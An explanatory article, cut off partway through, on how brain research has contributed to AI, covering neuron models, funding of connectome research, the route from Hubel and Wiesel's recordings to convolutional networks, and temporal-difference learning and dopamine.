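# How neuroscience and brain modelling feed into artificial intelligence

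## What a spillover from brain research is

In 1943, while trying to describe how the human nervous system works, the neuroscientists Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model in which each brain cell is a logic device that is either on or off. Their model was the first artificial neural network, the kind of program behind almost all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). They laid this foundation by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

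A spillover is a benefit that AI gets from brain research that had another purpose, such as treating epilepsy or finding out how animals see. If the research was funded in order to improve AI, the benefit is an intended transfer. The difference depends on why the research was funded, not on how people later use the results. If a medical charity pays for a map of a fly's brain in order to understand disease, anything AI developers get from the map is a spillover. The same map would be an intended transfer if an AI company paid for it to find better designs. Many projects have several backers with different reasons, so some cases are partly both. The distinction matters in practice because a funder can decline to pay for an intended transfer, whereas a spillover comes from research that people want for other reasons.

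### Brains and artificial networks

The working unit of a brain is the neuron, a cell that passes signals. It has three parts, as NINDS's *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US neurology institute, explains: dendrites, which branch like a tree and collect signals from other cells; a cell body; and an axon, the fibre that carries signals away. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the figure in Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?*

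A synapse is the junction where a neuron passes a signal to another cell. Chemicals cross it and open channels in the receiving cell, which changes that cell's electric charge. Some of these chemicals push the cell towards firing and others hold it back. If the charge crosses a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon and releases more chemicals at the far end. McCulloch and Pitts built their logic on the fact that a spike either happens or doesn't.

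Synapses also change with use. After strong or repeated signals, the receiving cell can add receptors, so the same signal has a larger effect next time. Other patterns of activity weaken the connection. Caltech describes these changes as important to learning and memory.

In mammals, much of the brain's processing happens in the cortex, the folded outer layer, which is central to perception, planning and language. It is about as thick as two or three stacked dimes, and folding allows more of it to fit in the skull.

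A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that join them. In September 2026 an international team published the connectome of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The nervous system is the size of a poppy seed and has 124 million synaptic connections, or roughly 740 for each neuron, according to the full release carried by WebWire. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, imaging each surface and then shaving off a layer about one ten-thousandth as thick as a hair. AI software stitched the images into a three-dimensional map.

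An artificial neural network copies this arrangement in outline. It is a program made of simple connected units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes one number on. The connection strengths, called weights, play the part of synapses. The physicist John Hopfield used a network with 30 units and 435 connections in 1982, and large language models can now have more than a trillion adjustable numbers (Davour 2024, *They used physics to find patterns in information*).

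Training sets those weights automatically, changing them a little at a time to reduce the network's error on example data. For example, a single unit might have one weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3. The unit outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low, and squaring that gap gives an error of 4. Raising the weight to 0.51 lowers the error to about 3.92, so the error falls at a rate of about 8 per unit of weight. Training moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, by a fraction of that rate. With a fraction of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8, and the error drops to 1.44. The process then repeats.

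Finding that rate for every weight is difficult in a large network, because a weight in an early layer affects the answer only through all the layers after it. Testing the weights one by one would take a separate run of the network for each. Backpropagation finds all the rates with one run forwards and one pass backwards. It starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Each weight *w* then becomes *w* − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η (eta) is the step size, 0.05 in the example above.

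Artificial neural networks resemble the brain only loosely. Most of their units pass on ordinary numbers rather than spikes, and have no equivalent of a synapse's chemistry. In a news report carried by Dawn, Mark van der Wilk, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, called the artificial network a mathematical construct "loosely inspired" by the brain.

### Who studies brains, and who pays

Most of the brain research that bears on AI records activity, maps wiring, studies patients or simulates circuits. Large projects combine these methods. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a dataset for which researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse while it watched videos, using a technique that makes cells glow when they are active. They then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and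 half a billion synapses. For many neurons, anyone can look up both what the cell responded to and what it connects to.

Simulation can start from recordings like these. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network trained to reproduce the responses of mouse visual neurons, including more than 70,000 from that same animal.

Work with patients yields data that mice cannot provide. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes the work of Nanthia Suthana, whose team records from deep inside people's brains as they walk or explore virtual environments. In a small pilot study of severe post-traumatic stress disorder, the team found activity patterns linked to fear and traumatic memories, and programmed implants to detect relevant activity and respond with stimulation.

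Much of the money for such work comes from medical funders. A prominent one is the BRAIN Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has funded since 2014. Its mission statement commits it to developing technologies that "improve how we treat, prevent, and cure disorders of the brain". An older page on its site, *Why is The BRAIN Initiative® needed?*, lists the disorders, including Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, epilepsy, schizophrenia and depression. The current roadmap, *Inventing the Future* (2025), opens with the same medical case, that a third of Americans live with a chronic brain disorder and that the cost to US health care is $1.5 trillion a year.

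From 2014 to 2022 the programme made more than 1,300 awards worth over $3.0 billion, according to NIMH's *The Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies® (BRAIN) Initiative*. Its budget has swung sharply since then. Congress funds it partly through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes and partly through the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount in advance for each year. The figures below come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from the Society for Neuroscience's notice *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

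| Fiscal year | Regular funding ($m) | Cures Act ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The BRAIN Initiative's Cures Act money ends with fiscal 2026. Unless Congress raises the regular funding, the programme will have about $234 million for fiscal 2027, roughly a third of its 2023 peak. In spring 2026, 150 organisations sent Congress a letter asking for $468 million, the level of regular funding in 2022, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. The chair of the coalition behind the letter justified the funding by pointing to future treatments and did not mention AI.

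Although the aims are medical, much of the research is not about any particular disease. The roadmap describes the programme's first decade as a focus on "disease-agnostic neurotechnology", meaning tools that work for any disorder. The BRAIN Initiative and two British medical funders, the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, helped fund an earlier fruit fly connectome, but Cambridge Network's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* states that the team had no specific medical application in mind. The funders reason, sensibly, that it is hard to say what has gone wrong in a circuit before anyone knows how a healthy one works. This general approach also makes spillovers likely, because an AI engineer might be able to use software that traces any neuron in any image but has no use for an epilepsy drug.

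The BRAIN Initiative has non-medical partners, including the National Science Foundation and the research agencies of the US military and intelligence services (DARPA and IARPA). Private foundations such as Kavli and Dana have also supported it. Its 2025 roadmap includes a strand called NeuroAI, which aims to use biological findings to guide "more brain-like AI models" that would in turn help neuroscientists. One attraction is energy efficiency, since a human brain runs on 15 to 20 watts. NeuroAI is an intended transfer to AI within a medical programme, although its last phase gives priority to health applications.

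AI companies also take part in brain research directly. Google Research was one of the groups that led the project to map the male fruit fly's connectome, and *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the map on Google's site. But the listed funders are medical and academic bodies, and Google described the map as a gain for neuroscience. A company's involvement is therefore weak evidence that the research was meant to feed into AI, and its reasons for paying are better evidence.

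### What can pass from brain research to AI

Five kinds of thing can make the crossing:

- Ideas: in 1949 the neuroscientist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the cells work together, and adjustable connections became the core of artificial networks.
- Software tools: a program that a laboratory writes to find cells in microscope images may find other objects in other images.
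- Data: the BRAIN Initiative's archives hold nearly 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes), and a developer can train an AI model on recordings as well as on text.
- Methods of analysis: a technique for working out what a neuron responds to can also work on a unit in an artificial network.
- Trained people: Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield for work on neural networks, had studied experimental psychology.

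A single project can supply several kinds of spillover, and some reach AI sooner than others. Anyone can download a program on the day of its release, but decades may pass before computers can make use of an idea.

### How to judge a debt

Three questions apply to every case: what brain research supplied, what AI developers took from it, and what they would probably have done, and when, without that research (the counterfactual).

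The answers to the first two questions can differ a good deal, as the 1943 model shows. McCulloch and Pitts supplied a theory of nerve cells as logic devices. Computer scientists noticed it early. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer cited only their paper, according to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, an essay on the shared history of the two fields. The network of simple units lasted in AI, but the idea that such a network should learn from data came later, with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958. Rosenblatt built on the work of neuroscientists such as Hebb, so that step also drew partly on brain research, though not the same research as McCulloch and Pitts's.

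Whether AI would have reached the same method without brain research is much harder to settle, and the size of the contribution depends on the answer. If engineers would have found the method two years later anyway, brain research saved AI two years, however important the method became. There were other ways to reach some of these methods. Statisticians had been choosing weights to reduce squared error since the early nineteenth century. Hopfield came to neural networks after an invitation to a meeting on neuroscience, but he based his own network on the physics of magnetic materials, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet that affects its neighbours. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski then extended it with an equation from the physics of gases. Nobody can test whether the physics would have been enough without the meeting, so answers of this kind are estimates. They are firmer where a rival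 method was already in use.

Researchers disagree about how much AI owes to neuroscience. Some credit brain research with many of AI's central ideas, while others attribute nearly all of its progress to engineering, data and computing power.

Some artificial networks behave like parts of the brain, but this resemblance doesn't show that their designs came from brain research. Two systems that face the same problem may arrive at the same solution independently, as birds and bats both evolved wings. Influence also runs from AI to neuroscience, and many leading models of the visual cortex are artificial networks. When researchers have trained a network to imitate neurons, as with the mouse recordings, the match between them is not evidence of where the network's design came from.

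Dropout is a harder case. This training technique briefly switches off randomly chosen units so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The Transmitter's essay traces it to the random misfiring of real neurons. The resemblance is clear, but dropout also stops a network from memorising its training examples, and an engineer could have arrived at it for that statistical reason alone. What inventors read, cited and said at the time is better evidence of influence than resemblance, so von Neumann's single citation counts for more than any similarity between EDVAC and a brain. Brain research can also benefit AI without any resemblance, as when an AI developer reuses software written to trace neurons in microscope images.

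## Visual cortex recordings and convolutional networks

A convolutional network is an artificial neural network that detects the same small patterns all over an image. These networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s. Their layout goes back to recordings from single cells in cats' brains, and people who credit neuroscience with advances in AI often cite these networks as an example.

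### What Hubel and Wiesel found

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, first at the eye institute of Johns Hopkins Hospital and then at Harvard Medical School, set out to learn what each stage between the eye and the cortex contributes to sight. Their main tool was the idea of a receptive field, which for a visual cell is the part of the retina where light changes the cell's firing. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Charles Sherrington coined the term for the area of the body surface where a stimulus can set off a reflex, and Hartline later extended it to vision. In the retina, Stephen Kuffler had found round fields, with a centre that excites the cell and a surrounding ring that inhibits it, or the reverse.

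Hubel and Wiesel began with Kuffler's round spots, but the cortical cells did not respond. In 1958, they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument and "the cell went off like a machine gun", as Hubel recalled in a passage quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to the thin, moving shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from several hundred cells in 24 anaesthetised cats and studied 45 of them closely, for two to nine hours each. They lowered a fine tungsten wire into the cortex until it picked up the spikes of one cell. They then shone small spots of light on different parts of the retina and mapped where light raised the cell's firing rate and where it lowered it. In a common pattern, a narrow strip where light raised the firing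 rate lay between two flanks where light lowered it, or the reverse. Light that covered all of these regions usually had no effect, because their responses cancelled out. One cell fired weakly in response to a small spot and strongly to a vertical bar of light 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees). It did not respond when the bar was horizontal.

In a larger study that followed, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classified 303 cells. They called 233 of them simple because a map of each cell's responses to small spots roughly predicted its responses to other shapes. The responses of most simple cells depended strongly on both the angle and the position of a bar. The other 70 cells were complex, and spot maps did not predict their responses. One complex cell responded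 to a thin bar almost anywhere in a field 3 degrees across, as long as the bar was horizontal.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain this. A complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle and whose fields sit at slightly different positions, so a line anywhere in the combined area excites at least one of them. Cells at a higher stage could then recognise a whole shape wherever it fell on the retina, and the brain would not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position. Hubel and Wiesel inferred this wiring, which nobody had observed, from the cells' responses and their arrangement in the cortex, and warned that the scheme "should not be interpreted literally".

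### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the scheme into a working program. An earlier network of his had treated the same letter in two places as two different patterns. Fukushima (1980) solved this in *Neocognitron* by alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells, modelled on simple cells, each detect a feature at one place. C-cells, modelled on complex cells, each take input from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring places, and respond strongly if any one of them does.

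Three pairs of these layers followed an input of 16 by 16 points. In Fukushima's illustration, an S-cell in the first pair detects the peak at the top of a letter A. An S-cell in the second pair detects that peak together with the joints below it, in roughly the right arrangement. A single C-cell in the third pair responds to the letter A anywhere in the image.

Fukushima divided each layer into 24 sheets of cells. All the S-cells in one sheet had the same pattern of input connections, shifted to different positions, an arrangement now called weight sharing. During training, the program picked a strongly responding cell in a sheet, strengthened the connections that had made it respond, and made the same change to every other cell in that sheet. Fukushima did not label the digits for the network. After 20 presentations of each digit from 0 to 4, each digit activated its own cell in the last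 layer, even if Fukushima moved or distorted the digit. The network could handle all ten digits only with careful tuning. He suspected that it needed more sheets, but his computer did not have enough memory to test this.

The cat recordings clearly influenced the network's design, since a diagram in the paper matches its layers one by one to stages in Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. Fukushima also knew where the match was poor. Experimenters had found that the relay station that passes on signals from the eye connects directly to complex cells, which it would not do in a strict hierarchy. He also wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses change in step with one another, as those in his model did.

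### How convolution works

A modern convolutional layer does the job of Fukushima's S-cells with simpler arithmetic. It uses a small grid of weights called a filter, often 5 by 5, and works through the image as follows:

1. Place the filter over the top left corner of the image.
2. Multiply each pixel under the filter by the weight on top of it, and add up the 25 results.
3. Apply a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and write the answer in the first cell of a new grid, called a feature map.
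4. Move the filter one pixel to the right and repeat, then do the same for every row.

In symbols, the sum at row *i* and column *j* is *y*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) · *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*), where *x* is the image, *w* is the filter, and *a* and *b* each run from 0 to 4.

A single row of pixels shows why this helps. Suppose the row is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, and the filter has two weights, −1 and 1. The output is 1, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to bright. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the mark moves with the edge. A pooling layer, the counterpart of the C-cells, then replaces each group of neighbouring outputs with their maximum or average. If it takes the maximum of each pair, both rows give 1, 0, so the shift no longer affects the result.

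The other advantage is that there are far fewer weights to train. A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 32 by 32 image at 28 positions across and 28 down, so the feature map has 784 units. The table compares three ways to connect the 1,024 pixels to those units, leaving out the constant that most networks add to each sum.

| Connections | Calculation | Weights to train |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit takes input from every pixel | 1,024 × 784 | 802,816 |
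| Each unit takes input only from its own 5 by 5 patch | 25 × 784 | 19,600 |
| All units share one filter | 25 | 25 |

The step from the first row to the second follows biology, since a cell in the visual cortex also responds only to its own part of the scene. The step to the third row does not, because no one has found a mechanism that keeps the synapses of distant neurons identical. A real layer uses several filters, each with its own feature map, but the reduction is still very large.

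Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used this design at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read zip codes. Their data included 9,298 handwritten digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. In earlier work the group had chosen the weights of the first layers by hand, but now backpropagation set all of them. The network had two convolutional layers, with 4 and 12 feature maps, each followed by a layer that averaged blocks of four units. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights. After about three days of training on a workstation, it misread 3.4% of the digits in a test set.

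In the paper, Le Cun and colleagues called the layout "reminiscent of the Neocognitron", but they justified weight sharing on engineering grounds. A detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts, and a network with fewer weights is more likely to handle new examples correctly. They credited the technique to a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

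### Does a false simplification count as a debt?

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman argued that the recordings had contradicted weight sharing from the start. He accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks. But in a feature map, receptive fields are shifted copies of one another, and the 1959 paper describes fields that differed from cell to cell. Their centres varied in width, some had lopsided flanks, and their sizes ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees. A 1974 study by Hubel and Wiesel, which Fukushima did not cite, found that fields also grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze. Gershman adds that weight sharing was valuable because of this departure from biology, which greatly reduced the number of weights.

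The variety of receptive field shapes does not by itself rule out weight sharing in the cortex. A layer can hold many filters, and the neocognitron had 24 sheets of cells per layer, so cells with differently shaped fields could belong to different sheets. Weight sharing fails as a description of the cortex only if the mix of cells changes from one part of the visual field to another. The measured sizes of the fields are also uncertain. Hubel and Wiesel wrote that the outer borders were often hard to find and that the size could depend on the stimulus.

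Gershman is right that weight sharing misdescribes the cat's visual cortex, because it assumes the same fields at every position, whereas the cat's fields change in size away from the centre of gaze. Fukushima did not need the 1974 study to learn this. The 1962 paper, which he did cite, already noted that fields are smaller in the part of the cortex that serves the centre of gaze.

Weight sharing is a false simplification of the visual cortex, but part of it still comes from biology. To explain the complex cells they had recorded in cats, Hubel and Wiesel drew a row of simple cells with identical receptive fields at staggered positions, which is essentially a small feature map. Engineers then extended the copies across the entire image and forced them to stay identical during training. Neither step came from a recording, and Le Cun's group justified both without mentioning the brain.

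So it makes more sense to divide the credit between brain research and engineering. Brain research supplied the layout, in which the network detects small features locally, pools the results over nearby positions, and repeats these steps. Engineers supplied the training method and the sharing of weights across the image. The engineers' part was larger if measured by the number of weights saved. In the table, local patches cut the number by a factor of about 41, and sharing one filter cuts it by a further factor of 784.

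However, an experiment by LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, suggests that the layout was valuable in its own right. They built a network with two convolutional stages to sort photographs into about a hundred categories, with 30 training images for each. With trained filters, it reached 65.5% accuracy. When they filled the filters with random numbers and trained only the final classifier, it still reached 62.9%. That result depended on two extra operations, one of which evens out local contrast and was inspired by models of the visual system. Without them, the network with random filters reached only 8.8%. Every version shared its weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the layout from that of weight sharing, but it does show that the design could achieve most of its accuracy without trained filters.

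The same paper groups convolutional networks and their relatives under the name "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures" and traces the idea to the 1962 recordings. This is a direct acknowledgement from the person most responsible for making the networks practical, although he wrote it two decades after that work.

### From cheques to photographs

Convolutional networks were in commercial use by 1993, when a system from AT&T began reading bank cheques. By the end of the decade it read more than 10% of all cheques in the United States, according to LeCun and colleagues. Google later used a convolutional network to find faces and licence plates in Street View pictures so it could hide them. For general photographs, however, most researchers still preferred methods that relied on hand-designed features.

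That changed in 2012 at the ImageNet contest, an annual event in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with five convolutional layers. Each program could make five guesses per image. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Most computer vision researchers switched to convolutional networks within a few years.

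The Toronto network had about 60 million weights, compared with 2,578 in the zip code reader, and was trained on two graphics processors. Fukushima had run out of memory at 24 sheets of cells. The Toronto designers also improved the training, for example with dropout, but they kept the basic plan of convolution, pooling and backpropagation from 1989. The main changes were far more data and computing power.

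In 2020 a team at Google showed that image recognition could work without most of this plan. Their vision transformer borrows the design behind large language models. It cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets every patch draw information from every other patch, however far apart they are. The design doesn't favour neighbouring patches, so the network has to learn from examples that nearby pixels tend to belong together. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million. The layout inspired by the cortex had made up for a shortage of training images, so it mattered less once more were available.

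Vision transformers keep the weight sharing of convolutional networks but drop the gradual build-up from small local fields to larger ones, which is the part that Hubel and Wiesel's work in biology suggested. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch of an image, and its first step is a convolution in which the filter moves a whole patch at a time.

Convolution remains common where computing power or training data is limited. In August 2025 Meta released DINOv3, a family of vision models whose largest member is a transformer with about 7 billion weights. Meta used that model to train much smaller convolutional networks for devices that cannot run a large transformer. Convolution has also spread to text. In July 2025 Liquid AI released LFM2, a set of small language models for phones and laptops. In the first versions, 10 of the 16 blocks use short convolutions over neighbouring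 pieces of text. In medical imaging, many programs that outline organs or tumours still build on the U-Net, a convolutional design from 2015.

### Other routes to convolution

Convolution is much older than neural networks. Engineers use it to describe what a filter does to a sound or a radio signal, and by the 1960s programmers were sliding small grids of numbers over images to find edges. They chose those numbers by hand. A convolutional network learns the numbers during training and stacks several layers of these filters.

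Speech researchers took the first of those steps without starting from the visual cortex. In 1987 the electrical engineers Homma, Atlas and Marks replaced the multiplication in a standard artificial neuron with convolution, so that it could respond to patterns that unfold over time (*An Artificial Neural Network for Spatio-Temporal Bipolar Patterns*). In October of that year, two years before the zip code reader, *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1987; published in a signal-processing journal in 1989) described a three-layer network, trained by backpropagation, that could find a feature of speech whenever it occurred. The network applies the same weights at successive moments of a recording, which makes it a convolutional network in one dimension instead of two.

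These routes bypass the cat recordings but still draw on some brain research. Both networks used artificial neurons, and Homma and colleagues trained theirs partly with a version of Hebb's rule. Hinton worked on both the time-delay network and the 1986 chapter that described weight sharing, so the speech and image work had a common source. Some of these researchers may also have had the neocognitron in mind.

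The other ingredients had alternative sources too. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons of the early 1960s had units that took input from small patches, around the time Hubel and Wiesel were publishing their results. Control engineers described the mathematics of backpropagation in the same decade. The recordings probably mattered most for pooling, because complex cells suggested both the operation and its place between layers of feature detectors. But engineers routinely reduced the resolution of a signal after filtering it, and could have tried the same in a network.

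Without Hubel, Wiesel and Fukushima, trained convolutional networks for images would probably have appeared by the early or middle 1990s, a few years later than they did. Reading zip codes and cheques was worth enough money to give someone good reason to extend the speech networks to images. The delay would have made little difference by 2012, when the necessary data and graphics processors became available. It would have mattered more if the lack of working cheque readers had led more people to give up on neural networks before then.

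## Animal learning, dopamine and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. A reward carries less information than the correct digit that the zip code reader had for every training image, because it measures how well the agent did without showing what it should have done instead. An AI system's designers choose its rewards, whereas in animals innate brain circuits help determine what counts as a reward, which interests AI safety researchers.

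Rewards also tend to come late. A chess program may lose forty moves after its worst mistake, so it has to work out which move caused the loss. The usual solution is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which closely matches the firing of certain brain cells. That match is one reason people list reinforcement learning among neuroscience's contributions to AI, but computer scientists had the method years before anyone noticed it.

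### The temporal-difference error

The value of a situation, or state, is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on. Later rewards usually count for less. If the discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts for 0.9 of its size, and the third for 0.81:

V(state) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen. The agent doesn't know the true values, so it starts with guesses. After each step it compares its old guess with a better-informed one, which consists of the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the state it has reached. The difference is the TD error, δ (delta):

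δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

The agent then adds αδ to V(state), where α (alpha) is a small fraction. A positive δ means things are going better than expected.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates the idea with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%. A conventional method waits until Saturday to correct both forecasts. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, so it needs less memory and often learns faster.

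Suppose a light comes on without warning and a drop of juice, worth 1, always follows. Each trial has two steps, from waiting to the light and from the light to the juice. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let the value of the light start at 0. No cue predicts the light, so the value of waiting stays at 0.

When the light comes on, there is no reward yet, and δ = 0 + V(light) − 0. When the juice arrives and the trial ends, δ = 1 + 0 − V(light). The agent uses this second error to update the value of the light.

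| Trial | V(light) before | Error at the light | Error at the juice | V(light) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

Over training, the error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 0.999, or about −1. With more steps between light and juice, the error would move back through them gradually, because each state's value is updated using the value of the next state.

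### From conditioning to an algorithm

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat responses that lead to satisfaction and drop those that lead to discomfort. Ivan Pavlov studied classical conditioning, in which a cue that regularly comes before food starts to trigger a response on its own. AI researchers borrowed from this work early. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine whose tentative choices became permanent after a "pleasure" signal and disappeared after a "pain" signal.

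By the late 1960s psychologists knew that pairing a cue with food does not always teach an animal that the cue predicts food. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this effect, called blocking, with a rule in which learning depends on surprise. The change in a cue's strength is proportional to *r* − ΣV, the reward that arrives minus the reward that all the cues together predict. The light already predicts the food, so the food is not surprising and the rat learns little about the sound. Two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, had published the same rule in 1960 as a way to train simple artificial neural networks.

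The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as a single moment, so it cannot explain second-order conditioning. In second-order conditioning, an animal learns that a light comes before food, then that a sound comes before the light, and begins responding to the sound even though food has never followed it. The TD error can explain this because it counts the value of the next state in the same way as a reward.

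The research that led to that error began with a theory about neurons. A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, suggested that each neuron is a hedonist that seeks a local version of pleasure and avoids pain. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) recalled joining a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the late 1970s to find out whether the idea had merit. Richard Sutton soon joined as a graduate student. They found that AI researchers had largely abandoned trial-and-error learning, partly because some mistakenly believed they were studying it when their programs were learning from examples with the correct answers attached.

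The project's final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), went to an Air Force avionics laboratory. The project was an intended transfer, since its backers wanted to know whether a theory of neurons could lead to better machines. The conditioning experiments it drew on were a spillover, because psychologists had run them to understand animals.

Four steps followed over the next decade:

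- In 1981 Sutton and Barto published a model neuron that learned from changes in its own output from one moment to the next. They wanted it to fit the facts of animal learning better than the artificial neurons then in use.
- In 1983, with Charles Anderson, they described a system with two parts. A "critic" learns values from TD errors, and an "actor" uses the same errors to decide which actions to repeat. It learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen.
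- In 1988 Sutton treated TD learning as a general method of prediction. He proved that, in certain cases, its estimates converge on the right answers. He wrote that until then there had been "no theoretical understanding of how or why they worked".
- In papers of 1987 and 1990, Sutton and Barto applied the improved method to conditioning again.

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined their TD learning method with a network trained by backpropagation. His program, TD-Gammon, learned backgammon by playing more than a million games against itself, and played almost as well as the world's best players. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. Older methods had to go through all of them, and Barto estimated that a single pass would have taken the fastest computers of the day more than 1,000 years.

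### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons deep in the brain release across wide areas, including those involved in motivation and choice. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice.

Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice should have come. The dip occurred more than a second after the light, with no other event to trigger it, so it must have come from an expectation inside the brain.

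Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that a dopamine neuron's firing rate is a constant base rate plus the TD error. In their simulation, cues came at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. Over repeated trials, the TD error moved from the reward to the earliest cue, as in the table.

Each type of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. The neurons fired in much the same way for a piece of apple as for juice, but not for a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth. They also responded briefly to some new objects that predicted nothing, which the simple model does not explain. In another experiment, juice that arrived half a second earlier or later than usual set off bursts again, so the neurons' firing depended on the expected timing of the juice as well as the expected amount.

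The idea met resistance at first. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Read Montague recalled that journals rejected the group's first primate paper seven times before it appeared in 1996. By 2019, Barto wrote that scientists almost universally accepted that dopamine bursts carry errors in predicting reward. He was more cautious about calling these TD errors, because the Rescorla–Wagner rule also produces errors when a reward is unexpected.

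The burst at the light favours TD learning, which also often predicts that the error will move gradually back from the reward to the cue. For years experimenters mostly saw the error disappear at the reward and appear at the cue, but in 2022 a Harvard team reported the gradual shift in mice, which also favours TD. The same year, another group argued that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward and work out what caused it, which would be a different kind of learning. The evidence for prediction errors is strong, but researchers still dispute the exact algorithm.

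### How much did AI take from animals?

Gershman, who argued against crediting biology for convolutional networks, is just as sceptical about the TD algorithm. Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper and 1990 chapter drew on largely the same experiments, but in his account only the chapter used the algorithm. If the animal data had pointed clearly to it, he argues, they should have found it in 1981. Instead, he says, they spent the years in between working out what problem a learning machine has to solve, and the solution then gave them a better model of animal learning. He concludes that animal learning inspired the algorithm only weakly and that biology played very little part.

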